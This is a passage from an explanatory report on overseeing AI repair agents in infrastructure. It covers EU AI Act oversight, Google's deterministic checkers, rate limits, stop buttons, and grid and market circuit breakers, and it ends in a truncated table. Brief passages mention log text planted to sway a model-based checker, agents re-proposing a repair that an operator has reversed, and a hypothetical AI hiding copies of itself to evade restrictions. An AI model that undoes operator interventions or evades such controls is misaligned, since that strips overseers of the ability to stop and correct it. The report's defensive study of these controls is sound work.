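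**Deleting and rebuilding an environment.** The reported outage of AWS Cost Explorer lasted 13 hours. At $1,000 a minute, a wrong deletion that caused the same outage would cost $780,000, so saving 24 minutes on the decision would justify an error rate of only about 3%, even if no data were lost. If the deletion could destroy the only copy of some data, no error rate would justify automating it. An agent can still prepare the plan, check the backups and list exactly what it would delete. A test environment that holds nothing unique could be an exception, but the software needs an independent way to confirm which environment it is about to delete. Grigorev's automation erased a live system because it could not distinguish that system from disposable duplicates.

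### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some infrastructure, the law will also affect how much a company can leave to software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, whoever provides such a system must make it possible for the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

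- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no response time. Sharma and Pursiainen read the Act as allowing fully automated operation, as long as people can oversee it.

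A repair agent has to be designed to stop safely. If someone halts a failover halfway through, the service may have two primary databases or none. The agent's design therefore needs to specify, for each step, whether to finish or undo the repair when told to stop.

#### Which systems it covers

The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance on the list, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, this category would cover only operators that a government has designated as critical entities, and only AI that directly protects the physical infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

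In its examples, the draft classifies a system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor stability as high-risk, along with an AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre. It does not classify AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load as high-risk. Most of the repairs in the table above would therefore probably fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists transparency and product-security rules for agents that write and deploy software, but not the high-risk rules. A simple failover rule may not count as AI, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output.

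The boundary is not settled. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act after the draft guidance came out, excludes AI that serves only efficiency, convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A repair agent whose mistake could cut off a hospital's electricity might therefore qualify even if its maker markets it to save time. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised final guidance by the end of 2026.

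#### When it applies

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed infrastructure systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Systems already in use on the starting date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and remain outside Article 14 for years. The exemption may be short if the supplier replaces the agent's language model every few months and regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

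#### Blame without power

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish argued that the human operator can end up protecting the technology and its makers in the same way.

An on-call operator could easily end up in this position if a company names them the overseer of 200 agents and gives them a stop button. The button is useless for any repair that finishes before the operator can start work, but the operator will still be on record as the responsible person on duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a related complaint that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. *Regulating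 AI Agents* finds the Act's approach poorly suited to systems that people use because they run largely on their own.

Article 14 offers some defence against this because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could reasonably decide that a stop button nobody can reach in time does not meet that standard. But the duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance is a weak safeguard, since the analysts in Microsoft's trial knew that the agent made mistakes and still deferred to it.

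Before appointing an overseer, a company can check for the problem by calculating the overseer's time margin for each repair. Where the margin is negative, the overseer cannot fairly be held responsible for an individual action. The people who chose to automate the repair and set its limits are responsible for that action, and the company should record their names when they make that decision.

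## Limiting, testing and stopping an automatic repair

Once a company has decided which repairs software may make, it has to enforce that decision. Written instructions to an AI repair agent are a weak way to do this, because the agent can misread them or lose track of them during a long investigation. Google instead lets its agents change live systems only through a separate program.

### How Google checks a repair

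Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the program Actus. Suppose AI Operator decides that one site is causing errors and proposes to drain it, which means sending its traffic to other sites. The paper doesn't fix the order of every check, but the drain would go roughly like this:

1. *Permitted tools.* Actus offers the agent a list of approved repair tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent can't run a script of its own. It has its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and gets access only when it needs it.
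2. *Plan.* The agent submits its request, and Actus fills in the details and turns it into an exact plan.
3. *Trial run.* A dry run predicts the effects of the drain without changing anything.
4. *Reason and conflicts.* Actus confirms that the drain relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way.
5. *Spare capacity.* Actus checks that there is enough capacity for the traffic elsewhere.
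6. *Risk score.* The score takes account of recent releases, other incidents, the service's remaining availability budget and the time of day.
7. *Rate limit.* Actus applies a cap that covers all callers, whether they are agents or people.
8. *Action and verification.* Actus carries out the drain and keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether it worked.

The fifth step would block a midday drain in the earlier three-region example, where the other regions did not have room. Google hasn't published the formula for the risk score or how many requests Actus rejects.

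#### Why the checker is fixed code

Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call Actus an agent, but its safety checks are deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Engineers can test these checks in advance, and the limits stay the same when Google changes its language models. A language model could take more of the context into account, but it might make the same misdiagnosis as the repair agent, especially if both read the same misleading log. An intruder could also plant text in a log to influence the model's decision. Such text would not change the result of a capacity check, which only compares numbers.

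Google used fixed checks for ordinary automation long before it had AI agents. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, described SRSly, a checker that dates from 2009. Other software sends it the name of a machine and the intended action, and receives a yes or no with a reason. A single failed rule blocks the action. Their example rules include these:

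- Software may reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it.
- At most 5% of a data centre's content-delivery machines may be rebooting at once.
- Nothing may disturb Google Web Search if its on-call operator has recently had a page.
- Upgrades to network switches stop if recent upgrades broke switches.

The switch rule is a circuit breaker because it automatically halts the upgrades when results are bad. The Web Search rule suits maintenance, which can wait, but it would block a repair when Search needed one. Actus has the opposite requirement, that an incident must be open. A checker that handles both maintenance and repairs must therefore take into account the purpose of each action.

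Fixed checks also depend on correct data. Perot and Schulman describe a script that sent retired switches for removal. After the underlying data changed, the script matched every load balancer of one type. The load balancers kept working only because the removal, by luck, never reached the devices themselves. SRSly's settings can be wrong too, so Google tests them, introduces changes slowly and keeps an emergency button. According to the slides, SRSly has prevented many outages, but no count is given.

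None of these checks can show that the diagnosis is right. A needless drain of a healthy site would pass them if somebody had opened an incident and the other sites had spare capacity, though it would do little harm.

### When the checker asks a person

Asking an engineer to approve risky repairs, as Actus does, works well for a single unusual case, but in a large outage many repairs become risky at the same time. If 20 requests arrive together and the operator spends five minutes on each, the last decision comes after 100 minutes. In Google's example of 17 minutes per outage, detecting the problem and getting the operator started take seven minutes, which leaves time for two decisions.

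The operator also has to make these decisions in poor conditions. In one outage described in Google's *Emergency Response*, constant alerts overwhelmed the on-call operators and made it harder for them to communicate. The method from Dai and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since it sends people fewer cases as they get busier.

A team can ease both problems by deciding beforehand what happens if nobody answers within, say, three minutes. For a drain, the software might move a tenth of the traffic and wait for the result. For a deletion, it should do nothing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't mention a time limit for approvals. A team could also let one approval cover a group of identical repairs, but then one careless decision would do more damage.

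### What a rate limit saves and costs

Without a cap, the 200 AI agents in the earlier example made 6,000 changes in the 15 minutes before somebody stopped them. If a cap allows the whole fleet five changes in any 10 minutes, the agents can make only 10 changes in the same period, five at the start and five 10 minutes later. If one change in a hundred is wrong, the expected number of mistakes falls from 60 to 0.1, and a person checking one change a minute could review all 10 in 10 minutes.

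The cap has to cover the whole fleet. If each of the 200 agents had its own allowance of five changes, together they could still make 1,000 changes.

The limit also has to count the machines affected, because one command can reach thousands. Google describes a case in which engineers sent two requests to shut down the same small server installation. On the second, the automation received an empty list of machines and passed it on as a filter. The machine database treated an empty filter as matching everything, so it queued the machines in all such installations worldwide for disk erasure. A cap of five commands would not have stopped this command, but a cap of 1% of these machines per hour in each data centre would have prevented most of the damage. The on-call operators switched off all the team's automation and moved the traffic to larger sites within an hour, but rebuilding most of the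 lost capacity took three days.

A rate limit may also have helped during a real outage at Google. A bad configuration change made Google's outward-facing systems crash, restart and crash again almost everywhere at once. The affected system limited how quickly it sent full updates to restarting programs. Google thinks this may have slowed the crashes enough for programs to answer a few requests between crashes.

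The same cap slows down a large repair that is right. At five changes per 10 minutes, restarting 2,000 servers takes about 67 hours. At 1% an hour, a rate that Perot and Schulman use as an example, working through a whole data centre takes 100 hours. For a repair that proceeds at a steady pace, a simple formula describes the trade-off:

**time to finish = time to notice a mistake ÷ largest acceptable share of machines damaged**

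A team that needs 15 minutes to notice a bad change and can accept damage to at most 1% of its machines must spread the repair over 25 hours. If better monitoring cuts the detection time to two minutes, the team can finish in 3 hours 20 minutes with the same 1% limit.

Restarting servers in growing batches is another way to save time. The software could restart five servers, check them for 10 minutes, restart 10 more, and keep doubling the batch size. It would start the ninth and last batch of the 2,000 servers after 80 minutes. A defect that appears within 10 minutes would affect five servers. One that takes almost an hour to appear would affect 315, so this method suits repairs whose defects appear quickly.

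Engineers sometimes need to exceed a limit, for instance to fix a security hole across the fleet. SRSly lets them override a rule, and the override expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove it. A shared cap can let a trivial repair use the last of the allowance just before an urgent one arrives. A team can prevent this by reserving part of the allowance for serious incidents. After October 2025, AWS promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer may remove. That cap will need similar care, because sometimes a large share of the machines really is broken.

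### Rehearsing a repair in a copy

Fixed rules cover the dangers engineers have thought of, and a simulation may reveal others. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a research system that first tries each proposed repair in a simplified copy of the service.

A language model ranks possible repairs of five types: restart, drain, traffic shift, rate limit and configuration rollback. A copy of the system replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds. It counts a service as harmed if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The blast radius is the total harm to all services within three steps of the target, with busier services given more weight.

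GuardedAct then calculates how safely the repair could be reversed:

**confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility)**

The system carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. Based on 30 past recoveries, the team set reversibility at 0.20 for a drain and 0.90 for a configuration rollback. A drain with half the blast radius of the worst candidate scores 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.6, which just meets the threshold.

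The formula is flawed because it only compares the candidates with each other. If every option is dangerous, a drain that is half as dangerous as the worst one still passes. A configuration rollback never scores below 0.9, so it passes however much harm the simulation predicts. An absolute limit on the blast radius, like the one Dai and colleagues use, would fix this.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a model social network with 30 running parts. They injected five kinds of fault 100 times each.

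| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s |
| Language model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from the short list of repairs, which is far simpler to build than a simulation. The rehearsal added about eight seconds per action, which hardly matters when 17 minutes are available but is noticeable when a 99.999% target allows only 100 seconds.

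GuardedAct also passed 35% of its proposed actions to people. If each trial involved one action, at least 22 percentage points of its 87.4% recovery rate came from trials passed to people. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, which leaves almost no time for a real reviewer to be paged and consider the action, so the test probably understates the delay from human review.

The copy can't reproduce everything that happens in a live system, and it relies on a complete map of which services depend on which. It also checks only for harm, so GuardedAct may carry out a harmless repair on the wrong service.

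*Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network as the simulator. The network learns from past faults to predict the effect of each step in a repair plan, and the software carries out the plan only if the predicted result is good enough. On a public collection of cloud faults, the system scored 0.89 for safety, compared with 0.58 without verification. A learned simulator can adapt to a system that nobody has fully described, but it is least reliable for faults unlike those in its training data, which are also the faults an agent is most likely to misjudge. It is therefore better to use it to reject bad plans before the fixed checks than to replace those checks with it.

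### Separating the right to read from the right to change

An AI repair agent spends most of its time reading logs and measurements, which requires no permission to change anything. Yang and colleagues divide the work in their system, AOI, so that the part that diagnoses can't change the service. An Observer generates hypotheses and selects the next step. A Probe runs read-only commands. An Executor makes changes, using only commands on an approved list, and can request one more reading before it acts. A fourth part condenses the output for the Observer, and the system logs every change.

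With this division, a mistaken diagnosis can't directly delete anything, and a command that the Probe runs by mistake does no damage. But the Executor still receives the Observer's instructions, so if the Observer identifies the wrong database as the cause, the Executor can restart that database with an approved command. The approved list therefore needs to limit targets as well as types of command, and Actus's checks on capacity and conflicts would still be useful.

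Separating the two rights makes some mistakes impossible, and a team can confirm this by giving the Probe a command that changes something and checking that it fails. This is a better reason for the separation than AOI's benchmark result. Yang and colleagues credit the separation with beating the previous best-of-five record on AIOpsLab by 24 percentage points, but AOI also has a different memory and a different way of condensing evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. The success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the agents did.

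### How much testing earns autonomy

At Google, an agent at first needs human approval for every repair. It can act alone on a given kind of incident only after a long enough record of success, measured against answers that experts have verified. Google also has answers labelled by software, but these contain mistakes, so a score based on them can be misleading.

A short calculation shows how long the record has to be. If an agent makes a mistake with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

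**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the earlier example, automation was worthwhile if the error rate was below 1.2%, and showing this takes 3 ÷ 0.012 = 250 trials without a mistake. If the agent makes one mistake, the team needs about 395 trials in total, or about 525 if it makes two.

An agent with an error rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of passing all 250 trials. A team that tests 20 versions with this error rate should expect one of them to pass by luck, so it should test the chosen version again on new cases.

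The trials also have to resemble the incidents that the agent will meet. Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials, but with only five kinds of fault, so the results are little help in predicting how an agent will handle other kinds. Real incidents are more varied but arrive slowly. With 10 suitable incidents a month, 250 trials take more than two years. By then the company will probably have replaced the language model, and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

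A team can collect trials faster by replaying past incidents, but a replay only shows which repair the agent chooses, not what the repair would have done. Repairs that people approved can also count as trials if somebody checks the outcome. Approval alone doesn't prove that a repair was right, because reviewers may have approved it out of habit.

### Fault injection and its blind spots

Teams can also test a system by causing a failure on purpose. In one test, Google planned to block access to one of a hundred databases to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, internal and external users lost access to important systems. The engineers tried to roll back the change but failed because they had never tested the rollback. They restored access within an hour using a different method that they had tested. The test uncovered hidden dependencies, but teams should test the rollback before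 they cause the failure.

To measure how much such tests miss, Kulkarni and colleagues mapped the paths by which faults in AI data centres spread between hardware, firmware (the software built into devices), management software and the layer that schedules jobs and repairs. On a platform with four years of repair records, a plan of 233 tests covered 7 of 34 paths. On two newer platforms, plans of 459 and 384 tests covered about a quarter of the paths. None of the tests exercised the firmware or the scheduling layer, or followed a fault from one layer to the next.

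Adding more tests of the same kind would barely have helped. In a simulation based on the oldest platform's records, a single scenario that followed a fault through all the layers raised coverage from 7 paths to 14. On one of the newer platforms, the team's method for choosing scenarios covered every path in 12 steps, while random choices from the same set typically took 14 steps. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing across layers, which a team can do without the selection method.

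The researchers then injected four faults into real hardware and found problems that their map had not predicted:

- One fault made sensors disappear. The health checker examined only sensors that returned data, so it raised no alarm.
- A coolant leak and an overheating processor led to two separate recommendations for urgent maintenance, although a leak can cause overheating.
- The monitoring software accepted a false temperature alarm without comparing it with the actual reading.

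Each of these could mislead an automatic repair that was working correctly. The researchers built the map from past repairs and design documents, so even full coverage of it leaves out failures that have never happened.

### Stopping a repair

Google's "Red Button" for AI agents lets engineers pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw across the whole company the agents' permission to act without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how long any of these takes.

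An outage at Google Cloud in June 2025 shows why the time needed to switch off a faulty change matters. The change that caused the outage included a "red button", a switch that could turn off the faulty part of the program. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25, and finished applying it everywhere after 40. Those 40 minutes are about nine times the monthly downtime that a 99.99% target allows.

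The outage continued in some places after the fault was stopped. Programs all contacted the same infrastructure as they restarted and overloaded it, which took another 2 hours 40 minutes to resolve, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. They should have waited a random and increasingly long time before each retry. Hochstein, in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), guesses that such behaviour is hard to test because a system rarely runs in the state that would trigger it. A timed drill of a stop button should therefore include the restart.

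Operators often don't need to stop an automatic repair completely. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention, in which a person pauses or adjusts an automated process for a limited time and the process then resumes by itself. For example, an operator could pause drains in one region for 30 minutes while repairs continue elsewhere. Because the process resumes automatically, nobody has to remember to switch the software back on. But if the operator suspects that the software is faulty, the pause should last until a person lifts it.

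#### Half-finished repairs

A paused repair can leave the system in a state that nobody designed. When Google installs a new version of a program in a cluster, for instance, a network failure halfway through may leave the files in place but not in use, or the program restarted with no way to verify it. The right response to a stop depends on the repair:

| Repair | State if it stops halfway | What to do next |
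|---|---|---|
| Drain a site | Some users still reach the faulty site | Finish if the other sites have room |
| Install an older version | Two versions run side by side | Hold if they are compatible, otherwise return to one version |
| Erase disks | Some machines are empty | Stay stopped and protect the rest |

Software that resumes after a pause may repeat a step. Repeating "send no traffic to this site" is safe, but repeating "move another 10% away" moves more traffic than intended. A step is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Google once paired its cluster set-up checks with fixes that were supposed to be idempotent, so that teams could run them every 15 minutes without harm. Some of the fixes were not idempotent, and an unreliable check that triggered one could leave the cluster in an inconsistent state.

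#### Machines that come back

An operator who shuts down a faulty program may see it return within seconds. Borg, for example, works towards a target state, such as 37 copies of the program. If the operator kills one copy, Borg starts another to get back to 37. To stop the program for good, the operator has to change the target to zero.

Another target may override that one. Many companies that use Kubernetes, an open-source system that grew out of Google's experience with Borg, keep the intended settings in files, and a separate tool makes the live system match them. If an operator sets the number of copies to zero by hand, that tool may set it back to 37. To keep the number at zero, the operator has to change the file or pause the tool.

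AI repair agents can undo an operator's work in a similar way. If an operator reverses a drain while the alert is still active, AI Operator may investigate again and propose another drain. Google describes the Red Button as a control over agents' actions, so pressing it would presumably not stop Borg from restarting programs. A safe order is to block new agent actions, change the target state, shut the program down, and check a few minutes later that it has not restarted.

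### Facebook's outage of October 2021

These controls only help if the operator can reach them. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to measure the spare capacity of Facebook's worldwide network, and it disconnected all the company's data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so (Facebook, 2021). The tool was the same kind of safeguard as Actus, and its failure shows why a team can't rely on a single checker.

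An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook used smaller sites to run the servers that translate its names into numeric addresses. The rule treated a site's loss of contact with the data centres as a sign that the site's own connection was faulty, and made the site stop advertising itself to the rest of the internet. This makes sense when one site fails, because others can take over. But all the sites lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, and nobody could find Facebook's name servers even though they were still running.

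Engineers could not connect remotely either, because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of their diagnostic tools depended on the unreachable name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures made it slow to enter the buildings and difficult to modify the equipment. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage lasted about six hours. That is almost seven years' worth of the downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows.

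Practice did help with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually because they had rehearsed the loss of whole regions in "storm" drills, though never the loss of the entire network.

Google fared better when its bad configuration change cut engineers off from many internal tools. Some moved to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. The backup tools worked, but Google concluded that engineers needed more practice with them. The quick recovery was also partly luck, because the engineer who had made the change happened to see colleagues complaining in a chat channel and reversed it within five minutes.

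A stop button therefore needs its own network connection, its own way to log in, and numeric addresses that work without the company's name servers. Engineers' manual repair tools need the same, because the agents could not make changes if Actus failed. According to Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, Google's principles for AI agents require every agent to have an automated or manual backup, and they let engineers keep ordinary automation that already works.

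Emergency access also gives intruders another way in. Facebook considered its strict security measures worth the slower recovery because they protect the company every day, and outages like this one should be rare. A company can limit the danger by letting the emergency connection pause automation but not start new changes. It can test this setup in a drill where engineers must stop the agents while the company network and its name servers are switched off.

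## Stopping failures that spread between organisations

A stop button works only on systems that its owner controls. When a failure spreads to other companies or countries, each operator can see and halt only part of it, so the damage can grow far larger than any one of them could cause alone. Engineers and regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in power grids and stock markets, where they use circuit breakers that act across many organisations without waiting for a person.

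### How a power grid protects itself

Power stations across continental Europe run in step, producing alternating current at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If customers use more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

Load shedding breaks this loop. Automatic switches called relays cut off blocks of customers when the frequency falls past set levels, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe, until demand matches supply again. Load shedding in Britain in August 2019 left over a million customers without power for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but the rest of the country kept its supply.

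Other relays each protect a single line, transformer or power station, and disconnect it when the reading there reaches a dangerous level. Neither kind of relay depends on identifying the cause of the problem.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, both kinds of relay operated in Spain and Portugal, but the whole mainland grid still collapsed and about 55 million people lost power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the collapse as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

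Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

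#### The half hour before

Power began to swing back and forth across the grid at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France responded with measures from an agreed protocol, including reconnecting ten lines and reducing Spain's exports. The swings stopped, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the swings.

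The panel judged that these measures had damped the swings. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) was more critical, and concluded that operators had treated the symptoms without removing the cause. It counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. Grid operators typically have software that checks the state of the system every 5 or 10 minutes, and people who switch equipment this often can change the system again before the software has checked it. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have an interest in who is blamed.

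So people had time to act, but they used it on a different problem. By 12:32 the swings had died down and the voltage was within its limits.

#### The last 84 seconds

The times and sizes below come from the panel's briefing and from *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), in which a power engineer at Imperial College London summarises the investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
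| By 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units have lost another 208 MW, and demand from local networks has grown by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, which removes 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect within about a second, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
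| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete |

Spanish rules made most wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a typical setting, a plant absorbs reactive power equal to about a fifth of the useful power it supplies. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the first 500 MW reduction in output therefore removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. The loss of the Granada transformer removed another 165 MVAr at once. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at the remaining plants until more of them disconnected.

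These plants disconnected while the voltage on the main grid was still below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts. Near Granada, it was 417.9 kilovolts. Some owners had set their relays to act too early. Many relays also measured the voltage inside a plant or its local network, where it can be higher than on the main grid. Operators watching the main grid could therefore see acceptable readings just before a plant disconnected.

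According to the final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The operators were awake and on duty. Google's five-minute target for an on-call operator to start work is more than three times as long as the whole collapse.

#### Which automatic actions helped

The relays on the French border did the most to contain the failure. When two grids fall out of step, large currents surge through the lines between them, and these relays open the lines. They kept the failure out of the rest of Europe, apart from brief disruption in a small area of south-west France.

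Load shedding raised the already high voltage further, because the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power and the lines carried even less load without them. The relays responded correctly to a falling frequency, but the frequency was falling because high voltage had disconnected the power stations. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout either.

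The overvoltage relays did the most harm. Each relay protected its own plant by disconnecting it, which made the next plant more likely to disconnect. Similarly, in October 2025, AWS's health checks removed working machines until the remaining ones were overloaded.

Spain lacked some automation that could have helped. At 12:32 about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand and didn't have time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The blackout therefore supports using more automation, provided that it responds to the right measurement.

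Portugal had better voltage control than Spain because its wind and solar plants help to provide it, and no Portuguese plant disconnected before 12:33:18. Portugal still lost power, and its operator could not control the failing Spanish plants. UKERC notes that Spain's operator had already identified the weakness in its rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

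#### How people restored the power

Restoration depended heavily on people. Operators re-energised some areas from France and Morocco. Elsewhere they used black starts, in which a power station starts without outside electricity, supplies a small, isolated group of customers, and then connects with neighbouring groups. Black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas.

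Voice links failed at local network companies and power stations, though the main grid operators' systems kept working. Small solar installations that nobody could control also made the islands unstable. The collapse had lasted 84 seconds. Portugal's grid was back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's by about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the collapse.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called the link with its neighbours crucial to the recovery. The lines to France had to be disconnected to protect the rest of Europe, then reconnected to help restore power in Spain. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years, and voice links that work for 24 hours without public networks.

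### The Flash Crash and market halts

Stock markets have a similar problem, except that traders can see a halt coming and change their behaviour.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report US regulators published that September, a fund company's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

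High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast trading programs were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their total holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these contracts for five seconds because waiting orders would have pushed the price too far in one step. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. Nobody at the exchange had to understand the cause of the fall, which researchers and prosecutors were still arguing about years later.

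The pause covered only the futures. Company shares trade on separate exchanges, where some prices kept falling and a few shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Another rule could halt the whole market, but its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and that threshold didn't apply after 2:30 p.m.

Regulators have since lowered the thresholds. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The index fell by more than 8% during the Flash Crash, so the current 7% threshold would have stopped all US share trading.

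#### Do halts calm trading?

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other firms reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended. The exchanges run the halts, so they were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

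In China, however, trading halts seem to have sped up a fall in share prices. In January 2016 the country introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January prices fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days.

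Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise even among rational traders. In its mathematical model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The Chinese case is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors also had other reasons to sell that week. But the Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, so investors had much more reason to hurry.

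The evidence favours a short pause that most traders don't expect over a long closure that they can see coming. Traders can rush to sell before a closure they expect. Load shedding doesn't have this problem, because power stations can't react in advance to a relay opening.

### Circuit breakers for AI

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes similar stops for AI. He addresses catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, so he would invest beforehand in physical safeguards, such as a power station shutdown mechanism that nobody can override by computer. Where control can be regained, he recommends two kinds of response.

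An *accidental* loss of control involves no opponent. For example, agents from many companies might compete for computing power or trade with each other too fast for anyone to follow, as in a flash crash. For these cases, Gruetzemacher would prepare automatic circuit breakers in advance and make them easy to reset, because the problem should end once the systems are separated.

In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. It might hide copies of itself and wait for the restrictions to end. Gruetzemacher proposes an escalation ladder, an idea taken from nuclear strategy. People would authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in force until they had confirmed that it was safe to relax it.

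He grades both responses by how much infrastructure they would disrupt:

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
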